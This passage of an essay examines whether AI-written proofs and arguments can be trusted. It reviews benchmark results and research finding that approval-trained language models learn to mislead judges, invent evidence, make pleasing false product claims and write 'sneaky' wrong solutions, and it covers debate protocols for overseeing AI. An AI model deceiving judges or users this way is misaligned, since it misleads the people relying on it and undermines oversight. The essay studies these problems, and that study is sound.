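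Extra rigour can be just as useless. Princeton's answer to the computability problem added an unnecessary hypothesis. Verifying that hypothesis took up most of the answer, and the conclusion was still false.

### Do human authors make the same mistakes?

None of these error rates has a human rate for the same task to compare it with. First Proof didn't ask mathematicians to attempt the ten problems in 24 hours, and Li and colleagues didn't ask any to prove Euclid's propositions from scratch. Euclid's own proofs might not have been marked fully correct, because his first one constructs an equilateral triangle from the point where two circles cross, and his axioms don't guarantee that they cross.

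The October release from OpenAI has the same problem. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 others that had needed repairs within four days. They describe this as normal for frontier research, which may be right, but they don't give a comparable figure for human work. The count was also bound to rise if people kept reading, since only 42 per cent of the results came with a complete computer-checked proof.

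Software that checks published human work line by line finds some of the same faults. *KAPPA* (2026) used language-model agents and the proof language Lean to check a statistics paper already known to contain an error. It recorded issues, some of them minor, in eight of the 12 results it examined. One proof shifted a function so that its value at zero was zero, a routine simplification that the setting didn't allow. This is the same kind of mistake as applying Schwartz's theorem to maps that stretch.

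Human-written papers also misstate conditions. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a misprint in the proof of a theorem about quantum computation. The published proof required a number *k* to be at least *md*, but a later step requires at least 400*md*. If *m* and *d* are both 10, the printed condition allows *k* to be 100, but the proof requires at least 40,000. The theorem holds with the stricter condition.

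Neither example is a fair sample of human mathematics, since somebody had a reason to pick each paper. But they make it hard to treat a false simplification or a wrong condition as a sign that a machine wrote the text. Citing a nonexistent proposition from a colleague's paper seems different, because an expert who did it knowingly would be committing fraud, and one who misremembered would usually discover the mistake when looking up the proposition's number. Abouzaid's remark that no human who understood the words would make such errors also suggests this, although it is one person's impression.

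### What newer models still get wrong

First Proof tested newer systems in a third round in October 2026, using ten problems that had human solutions of up to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers again graded anonymous answers, but this time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and systems could lose marks for a wrong answer. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil, now running mainly on OpenAI's newer models, got nine right. GPT-6 Astra, the successor to the OpenAI model used in the June round, got seven right on its own for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

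On easier material, errors have become hard to find. When Li and colleagues repeated their Euclid experiment with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the automated check found no errors in either model's 465 proofs. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of OpenAI's ten August results and found no confirmed substantive errors that remained unresolved.

The habit of compressing the hard part of a proof seems to have lasted longer. One of the August results is an inequality about the volume of convex bodies. A specialist asked for major revisions to its proof because several analytic steps were too brief to verify independently. The specialist had no counterexample, and another reviewer wanted only minor changes. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the proof as incompletely verified, which they think is more accurate than averaging the two opinions.

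Citations have improved substantially but are still a weakness. In October, reviewers judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's. An inadequate citation can be a missing credit or a false claim about a source, so Astra's other six answers did not necessarily contain invented theorems. Exposition was generally weak, and even ProofCouncil received negative average scores for about a third of its answers.

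Penalties for wrong answers changed how one system behaved. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores for all five systems, including Siege, a set of instructions that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude Opus 5.5. Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and answered three of the other five correctly. Declining spares a referee from reading a doubtful proof, but she would still have had to find the two wrong answers among the five submitted.

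How often a machine-written proof is wrong also depends heavily on which system wrote it. In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got seven proofs right on its own, while MerLean, a harness whose listed models include GPT-6 Astra, got four. Humanize, a system built on a downloadable Chinese model, got none right, and all its answers contained major errors. Reviewers thought Humanize was generally less capable than the best model of December 2025. A referee who is told only that "an AI" wrote a manuscript could be reading the work of any of these systems.

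## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Training can teach a language model to write errors that readers miss, even if no one intends this. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding some answers over others, and what it learns depends on who or what decides the reward.

### Two ways to win approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people say which of a model's answers they prefer or whether an answer seems right. Asking a person about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make it more likely to write answers like those that scored well.

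An answer can score well because it is right or because the judge hasn't noticed that it is wrong. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and a judge approves 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, or 60 answers in all. If training raises the number of right answers to 70 and she approves the same percentages as before, she will approve 68 answers, 12 of them wrong. She will also approve 68 if the model still gets only 50 right but its wrong answers become convincing enough that she approves 56 per cent of them. In that case, 28 of the approved answers are wrong. A developer who sees only the number of approvals can't distinguish the more accurate model from the more convincing one.

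Training also affects some errors more than others. A mistake that the judge catches lowers the score, so the model makes it less often, but a mistake that she misses costs nothing. After enough training, one would expect the remaining mistakes to be mostly of kinds that such judges overlook. This would be bad news for a referee who checks selectively, because the steps that everyone skims are where a mistake is least likely to lower the score. (Picking the most convincing of many drafts could do something similar without any training.)

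Developers can instead reward correctness automatically, by comparing a final answer with a known one or by running a program on a set of tests. A wrong answer then gets no reward, however persuasive it is, unless the tests miss the error. But the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the reasoning, so it doesn't particularly encourage the model to keep it readable. Proofs are harder to reward automatically because they have no answer key. Unless a proof is written in a language such as Lean, which software can check, a person or model has to judge whether it holds, and training can again reward the model for convincing the judge.

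### The same judges, before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models on two tasks and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which.

In one task, the model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. It had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The judges were 35 native English speakers hired on Upwork, a website for freelancers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes for each question. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

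The other task was to write programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to judge each program. They could run it and write their own tests. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose two because judges in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

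| Task | What the training rewarded | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on this kind of question | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely improved. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed doesn't explain the rise in false acceptances.

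The judges' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After training, the invented evidence supported the model's conclusion, and its arguments no longer began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Its wrong programs became more tangled and had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job). One of these programs passed every test its judge wrote, but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The model's program for the same problem before training passed 58.3 per cent, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

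The judges do not seem to have become careless. Those assessing programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after training (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But those assessing answers to reading questions had only three minutes, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read 3,800 words, so they could only search the passage for support. Even with answers written before training, their verdicts were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The reading results are therefore little evidence about people who check an argument properly.

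The programming students are a better comparison with referees, since they knew the subject and could test the work. But when they found a program hard to read, they relied on tests instead of working through its logic, much as a mathematician tries a doubtful statement on a few examples and reads on. The training had rewarded programs for passing the same sort of tests the students used.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the wrong answers misled people far less often. On the reading task, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and judges tended to choose "unsure". This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than extra training itself.

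### Did a faulty set-up cause the result?

The main challenge came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). They had planned to build on the experiments, but found problems in the code. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. The language model received only the beginning of the story during training, which in about 87 per cent of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models learned to answer with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

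They then changed one of the three experiments, the one that used chatbot users' preferences. They switched to a newer model, gave both models the full story and had the language model reason before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50. They did not repeat the part with human judges.

It is still unclear which change caused the different result. When Chandna and colleagues removed the full stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising as accuracy fell did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, which may also depend on the particular model or on how it was asked to answer.

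The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged the dense code that the students found hard to read. They didn't rerun this experiment, so its result is open to doubt, but nobody has overturned it.

Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since people who judge long answers often lack the time to check them against the sources. This defense has some merit, but a developer who knew that her model couldn't see the story would surely fix that. The criticism makes it hard to use the figures to estimate what ordinary training does. It doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models.

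The two studies suggest that the effect depends on what the model can learn. Being right is a good way to earn approval if the model can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it. If neither is true, the model can only get better at sounding right. Difficult research problems may well be closer to this second situation than reading questions are for someone who has the story.

### False claims that please the customer

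*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in models that did have the relevant facts. The models acted as shopping assistants. A customer might want a phone that supports 5G, and the assistant had a table that listed the cheapest phone as having 5G, listed it as lacking 5G, or left that information out. The researchers compared the models before and after training them to satisfy users.

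When the table didn't show whether the product had the feature, one model falsely presented it as having the feature 20.9 per cent of the time before training and 84.5 per cent afterwards. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. Liang and colleagues also used the probabilities the model gave to possible answers to estimate what it treated as true. These estimates suggested that training had changed what the model reported more than what it treated as true.

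This result supports the idea that training on approval can produce pleasing falsehoods, and the missing stories can't explain it. But another model classified the assistants' claims, and the experiment didn't measure whether customers noticed the false ones. It also rewarded immediate satisfaction, and a customer who hears good news about a phone may be satisfied only until it arrives. A referee who rewards correct proofs has a different aim, though she can misjudge whether a proof is correct.

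*The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses the results of Wen and colleagues to illustrate a mathematical theory of how a faulty reward can push a model into a different style of behaviour. It takes their figures as given and appeared before the criticism, so it isn't independent confirmation of their results.

### When only the answer counts

Rewarding only correct answers can instead make solutions hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model this way on grade-school mathematics. It became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

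The researchers asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The contractors could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones written before the model had this training, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions from later in the training.

To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge them. They then trained the larger model in two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. Before each new round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the sneaky prover's.

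In one sneaky solution, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons rather than three and pay $100 each rather than $75. Everything after the division follows correctly. A reader can find the mistake by doing the division herself, but not by only checking that division is the right step.

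By the end of training, the contractors judged the helpful solutions as accurately as those from before training, and the model solved substantially more problems. It still did worse than the model rewarded only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60 and 80 per cent, respectively.

Kirchner and colleagues also reported that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but this comes from a ten-person pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their verdicts. The pilot also included solutions by a model that was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. People's accuracy on these did not change significantly from round to round.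 This is slight evidence against the effect Wen and colleagues found, but the pilot was weak, and the model learned to convince a small verifier rather than a person.

Later work suggests that accuracy and readability needn't conflict. Kim and Lee used one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The solver alone got 57.0 per cent of a set of school problems right, and the two models together got 56.9 per cent. A single model that they trained in much the same way as Kirchner and colleagues had done got 22.3 per cent. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

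Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small open models on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only correct answers. They then gave another model the written reasoning, with and without the original question, to see whether it reached the same answer both times. If the reasoning is complete enough, the question should add little. On 17 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning became less complete by this measure. When the task was to rearrange a grid of numbers, answers could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan, but in geometry the model tended to write out more of the calculations. Adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning made the reasoning better without making the answers less accurate.

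More accurate models don't reliably produce reasoning that weaker models can use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They gave weaker models the opening part of each and measured how often they could finish the problem. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to be somewhat less useful to the weaker models (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for usefulness, although Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was among the four most accurate.

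Neither study used human readers, and a comparison between finished models can't show that their training caused the difference. Both studies also examined the reasoning that models write before an answer, which may be very different from a finished proof. Still, they give reason to doubt that a more accurate model will also explain its answers better.

An unreadable proof is still less dangerous to a referee than a convincing wrong one, because she can send back a proof she can't follow. The contractors couldn't send a solution back, since they had to mark every one true or false within 45 seconds.

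### What explanations do for ordinary readers

An explanation can mislead people even if nobody trained the model to win approval. In Steyvers and colleagues' *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people judged how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right, and they tended to overestimate its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The participants weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions, so longer explanations may not have given them much more that they could check.

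In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether factual claims were true, using either a model's explanation or passages from a search engine. Those who read explanations were faster than those who read passages and about as accurate overall, but they relied on the explanations too much when these were wrong. Showing them arguments for both sides reduced this problem, though it didn't make them more accurate than the people who read passages. Those with only an explanation mostly had to take its facts on trust because they had no passages to compare the claim with.

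Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a model write misleading explanations. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation*, 1,192 people each made 20 judgements about news headlines. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines more than simply labelling them true did. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not necessarily protect people. However, they found explanations less credible when the logic failed. This fits the difference between argument and testimony, since readers could check the logic from the page but not the facts.

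Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, account for such results by arguing that an explanation helps someone decide whether to follow an AI's advice only as far as it lets her verify that the advice is correct. A line drawn through a maze lets anyone check whether the route crosses a wall. A paragraph on why a headline is probably true is much less helpful if the reader can't check the facts in it. Fok and Weld think most decisions people make with AI advice are hard to verify, whatever the explanation looks like.

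A proof is more like the maze, at least for a reader who knows the field. None of these experiments gave specialists hours to work through a single argument, so the results can't show that a referee would be misled in the same way. They are more relevant to the parts of a paper that the referee doesn't check, where she is in much the same position as someone reading about a headline.

Knowing that a machine wrote the text may help a little. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), people who weren't professional debaters argued with a model about subjects they had chosen. They were more critical of its arguments when they knew or suspected it was an AI. There were only 38 such debates, and more critical readers may not be more accurate.

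### An experiment on unhurried experts

The First Proof referees' reports can't show whether training on approval made the errors harder to find, since nobody compared models trained that way with models that weren't.

To test this directly, researchers could take three copies of one model, leave one unchanged, train another on referees' approval and train the third on proofs that a computer could confirm. All three would attempt the same problems, and referees would judge the written proofs in their own fields without knowing which copy wrote them. The referees would have access to the literature and as much time as they wanted. Some of the proofs would need to be correct, or a referee could do well by rejecting everything. Someone would also have to establish independently which proofs were wrong.

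If referees passed wrong proofs from the approval-trained copy more often than wrong proofs from the other two copies, that would be good evidence that the training misleads experts too. Giving some referees an hour and others a week would show how much extra time protects them. If the difference disappeared among referees who had a week, haste would better explain it.

The experiment would need about 140 verdicts on wrong proofs from each of the two copies being compared to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the false acceptance rate from 20 to 35 per cent. Mathematicians say they spend eight to ten hours refereeing an average paper, so these verdicts would take at least 2,200 hours, not counting those on correct proofs or on the third copy's proofs. Wen and colleagues' entire human study took 150 hours. Shorter proofs would take less time, but referees could check them completely,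 so one would least expect them to be misled.

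## How much should the source still count after an argument has passed a check?

Suppose a referee approves a proof and only afterwards learns that a language model wrote it. If her check has made the source irrelevant, she can let her verdict stand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, defended a similar view in a 2007 essay, claiming that argument screens off authority.

### A sprinkler behind a hedge

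Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener with only their word to go on might give the geologist's claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and the boy's 10 per cent. But if both present equally good, full technical cases, and their references check out, the geologist's claim is at most slightly more credible.

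He explains this by cause and effect. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments tend to persuade experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and a listener who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign. He compares this to a garden sprinkler that is on for a tenth of the night and makes the path slippery for 90 per cent of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9 per cent chance that the path is slippery. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should think 90 per cent, and learning that it is night doesn't change this, because the sprinkler screens off the time of day.

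Yudkowsky thinks authority always matters to some degree. The listener has to be able to follow the argument, an expert is more likely to know of evidence against it, and judging a step may take thirty years of experience. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But when he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, he trusted the algebra over Jaynes's authority.

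A referee also cannot directly observe whether an argument is sound, and knows only that it seemed sound when she checked it. Suppose the sprinkler is behind a hedge, never runs by day, and has a 10 per cent chance of being on at any moment at night. It always hisses when it is on, but the wind makes the same noise a tenth of the time when it is off. Someone who hears a hiss at night should think there is a 53 per cent chance that the sprinkler is on, while someone who hears it at noon can be sure it is the wind. Because the listener can't see the sprinkler, the time of day still affects what he should conclude from the hiss. A referee's verdict is like the hiss, so the source of an argument can still matter after the argument passes her check.

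### What a pass is worth

The value of her verdict depends on three numbers. Let π be the share of this source's arguments that are sound, *a* the chance that she passes a sound one, and *f* her false acceptance rate, the chance that she passes a flawed one. Of everything the source produces, a share π*a* is sound and passes, and a share (1 − π)*f* is flawed and passes. The chance that an argument is sound, given that it has passed, is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

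P(sound | passed) = π*a* / (π*a* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose a referee passes 95 per cent of sound arguments and 20 per cent of flawed ones. If she reads 1,000 arguments from a source that is right 80 per cent of the time, she passes 760 sound ones and 40 flawed ones, so 95 per cent of those she passes are sound. If the source is right only 20 per cent of the time, she passes 190 sound ones and 160 flawed ones, so about 54 per cent of those she passes are sound. A referee who passed an argument assuming it came from the first source should therefore check it again if she learns it came from the second, even though the text is the same.

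The table gives the chance that an argument is sound once she has passed it, for other sources and other false acceptance rates. In every case, she passes 95 per cent of sound arguments.

| Share of the source's arguments that are sound | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.2 | *f* = 0.05 | *f* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |

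The source stops mattering only in the last column, where the reader never passes a flawed argument and so every argument she passes is sound. In every other column the source still matters, and it matters more as her check gets worse. To be 95 per cent sure of an argument from the least reliable source, she would have to pass no more than one flawed argument in 80.

The source can also affect *f*. Referees miss more of a writer's mistakes when those mistakes are in steps they skim. The students who judged programs accepted more incorrect programs after the model had trained on easy tests. If a source is right 20 per cent of the time and its errors are also hard to see, so that *f* is 0.5 instead of 0.2, an argument that passes has only a 32 per cent chance of being sound.

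A reliable source raises π whether it is a person or a machine, so none of this is a general reason to discount arguments from machines. ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right in First Proof's October round. Ten problems are too few to establish its true success rate, but if that rate were 0.9, a pass from this referee would make its next proof on a similar problem 98 per cent likely to be sound. A proof from Humanize, which got none right, would be far less likely to be sound after the same pass.

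Trusting a source can also undo some of its advantage, because the reader checks less carefully. Suppose a referee skims a paper by an eminent author whose proofs are right 95 per cent of the time, and skimming raises the share of flawed proofs she accepts to 50 per cent. A proof she accepts is then 97 per cent likely to be sound. If she works carefully through a proof from a source that is right only 80 per cent of the time, and accepts just 5 per cent of flawed proofs, one she accepts is 99 per cent likely to be sound.

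However, once the reader has found a flaw, such as a counterexample to a lemma, the author's record no longer bears on whether the lemma is true, just as Jaynes's reputation couldn't make his faulty algebra correct.

Hardly any referee knows her own false acceptance rate, *f*. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study checks for which she could at least work out an upper limit. For example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser tests the claim against fixed records of each speaker's and room's requirements. If she picks one of 50 requirements at random, she has at least a 1 in 50 chance of exposing a bad schedule, however cleverly the model answers her questions. This limits *f* for every source, so provenance matters only through π.

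Checking only one of the 50 requirements is a very weak test, but Zhang and colleagues point out that each added check gives a correct claim another chance to fail. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1 per cent of the requirements she checks, a perfect schedule passes 25 checks 78 per cent of the time and all 50 only 61 per cent of the time.

### The best of ten drafts

The false acceptance rate is the chance that a referee passes a single flawed argument, but someone with a language model can easily produce ten. If each of ten flawed drafts has a 20 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 89 per cent.

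Suppose a model can solve a fifth of the problems in some field. It writes ten drafts for each problem, all sound if it can solve the problem and all flawed if it can't. A user shows a colleague the drafts for one problem, one at a time, and submits the first that the colleague approves. That draft has a 22 per cent chance of being sound, compared with 54 per cent if the user had asked for a single draft and the colleague had approved it. The colleague's approval of one draft out of ten is almost worthless as evidence, even though he read each draft as carefully as he would have read a single one.

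The journal's referee sees one draft and doesn't know about the other nine. She still has an 80 per cent chance of catching the flaw if different mistakes fool her and the colleague, but she will probably pass the draft if the same mistakes fool them both. The way somebody chose the text misleads her, as with the twenty bases for 2,047.

This calculation is close to the worst case. A model may well make the same mistake in all ten drafts, so they tend to pass or fail together, which brings the 89 per cent back towards 20. Selection can also help when some drafts are sound and others aren't. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, describes experiments in which weaker models judged stronger models' work on programming, puzzles and formal proofs. Picking the outputs the judge rated highest raised accuracy, but it could also over-fit, favouring outputs that suited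 the judge's particular weaknesses. Where over-fitting occurred, longer debates between models about the output reduced it.

### Every step right and the conclusion wrong

A reader usually wants to know whether a conclusion is true, not just whether the steps towards it are correct. Correct steps guarantee a true conclusion in a proof with true premises, but in most other writing an author can get every step right and still mislead by leaving things out.

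Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers a salesman who may not lie but may choose which truths to tell. In the essay's simplest example, a coin comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The listener's conclusion should depend on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Each head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads, so if the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. But if the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

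A language model asked to support a claim may follow yet another rule. Suppose twelve towns have lowered their speed limits. If lower limits work, road deaths fall in three-quarters of towns that try them, and if they don't, deaths fall in half by chance. A model writes an article about five towns where deaths fell, and every figure in it is accurate.

If the model had picked the five towns at random, each would be 1.5 times as likely to show a fall in deaths if the policy worked as if it didn't. Together they would favour the policy by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and a reader who started at even odds should be 88 per cent confident that lower limits work. If the user had instead asked for five towns where deaths fell, the model could have found at least five among the twelve 99.7 per cent of the time if the policy worked, and 81 per cent of the time if it didn't. The article would then favour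 the policy by only about 1.2 to 1, and the reader should be just 55 per cent confident. She can't tell from the article how the towns were chosen, so she needs either the prompt or the results from the other seven towns.

Yudkowsky draws a similar contrast in *The Bottom Line*, between someone who examines the evidence before writing down an estimate and someone hired to argue for the answer favoured by whichever seller paid more. Only the first person's conclusion would have changed if the evidence had been different. A user can put a model in either position by asking whether lower limits work or by asking for an article in favour of them, and the two responses might look much the same.

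People have always hired advocates, but a language model can now write the case for very little money. *Who is arguing for?*, an article in The Argument, quotes the Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal, who had become cynical about debate because a model can produce a cogent-sounding case for almost any position. In response, the article argues that an argument has to withstand the best counter-argument in front of an audience that can compare the two. One reader was less hopeful because the smooth prose of model-assisted arguments made their flaws harder to pin down.

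Weisenthal's worry has a basis in probability. A good case for a claim is evidence for it only to the extent that good cases are harder to make for false claims than for true ones. Readers used to have some protection because arguing a weak position well took a skilled advocate and a lot of time. If anyone can now get a respectable case for either side in a minute, the existence of such a case is much weaker evidence.

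Courts hear two selective advocates so that somebody has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works nearly as well as one honest inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but many questions have more. He also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. A reader who already knows the best case for her own side has no reason to think an opponent is hiding more support for it, so the facts the opponent cites still count. A reader should be most careful when the subject is new to her and she has heard only one side.

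Deductive proofs largely avoid the problem of omitted facts. If the premises are true and the steps are valid, no further fact can make the conclusion false, so an author gains nothing by leaving one out. In other kinds of argument, a missing fact can undermine the conclusion even when the stated premises are true. If a traveller reads in the timetable that the ferry leaves at nine every day, and her watch shows a quarter to nine, she has good reason to expect a ferry in fifteen minutes. She loses that reason if she sees a notice about a strike, although the timetable and her watch are both correct.

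Nearly all arguments about policy and forecasts are of this second sort. A forecaster who expects a new airline to fail might point out that most new airlines fail but omit that most of those with this much money survived. Philosophers often write valid arguments but support the premises with imagined cases, and an author can choose cases that favour her view. Readers may agree about every case and still not know what they would have thought of the ones the author tried and dropped. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns of a related difficulty for automated judges, for which plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones in subjects that lack the objective answers of mathematics.

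On an open question, the source therefore still matters even after a perfect check of the steps. When *f* is zero, the referee can be sure that the argument contains no mistakes, but she still has to ask what its author searched for and what he discarded. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he remarks that experts are more likely to know of contrary evidence, which makes their authority partly a sign that there isn't much more to find.

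### A flaw that nobody can find

A reader could at least look for omitted evidence. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described arguments containing a fatal error that nobody can feasibly locate, including the person making the argument. They had been testing a proposal for supervising AI systems in which two models debate a question in front of a human judge. In their tests, people played the models.

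They show how this could work in pure logic. An arguer defending a false claim F picks another claim A that neither side can settle, then asserts that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The opponent can be certain that one of the two is false but has no idea which. The arguer can keep splitting each assertion in two in a similar way. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false.

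A reader who checks ten of those steps at random has less than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the false one. Even if she judges each step perfectly, she would accept about 99 per cent of such flawed arguments, along with all the sound ones. If the source is right 20 per cent of the time, a pass would raise her confidence in its argument to only 20.2 per cent. Nearly all of that confidence still comes from what she knew about the source.

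Barnes and Christiano's second example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some value and none above it, and an opponent who could always tell which claim to attack could factor the number. They don't think this example would fool a judge, because a search for factors looks unlike an ordinary proof. They were worried because, for all the physics questions they were studying, they could construct arguments for wrong answers that seemed indistinguishable from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them already had about 30 steps each when they were less than half written out.

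They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it has many flaws. This is a problem for anyone who checks only samples of a very long proof, but not for someone who works through every line of a four-page one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each smaller claim is to be true, not find the flaw. The prover then challenges the estimate for one of these claims as too high or too low, and the models repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

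Suppose the prover has divided a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and doesn't know which. The estimator gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks a part and bets that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. An honest prover who knew that all ten parts were true would gain 0.1 every time. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding a flaw where nobody, including itself, can find it.

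The result assumes that the human judges the last claim correctly, and that the estimator has somewhat more computing power than the prover and time to adapt to its strategy. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, not each one. To win, an honest prover must be able to answer every smaller question that comes up, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the parts can't have a large effect on the whole. An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which broke the main theorem, and three of the researchers later found and fixed the mistake. The rules reject a true claim if it has no stable argument, erring towards turning down good arguments rather than accepting bad ones.

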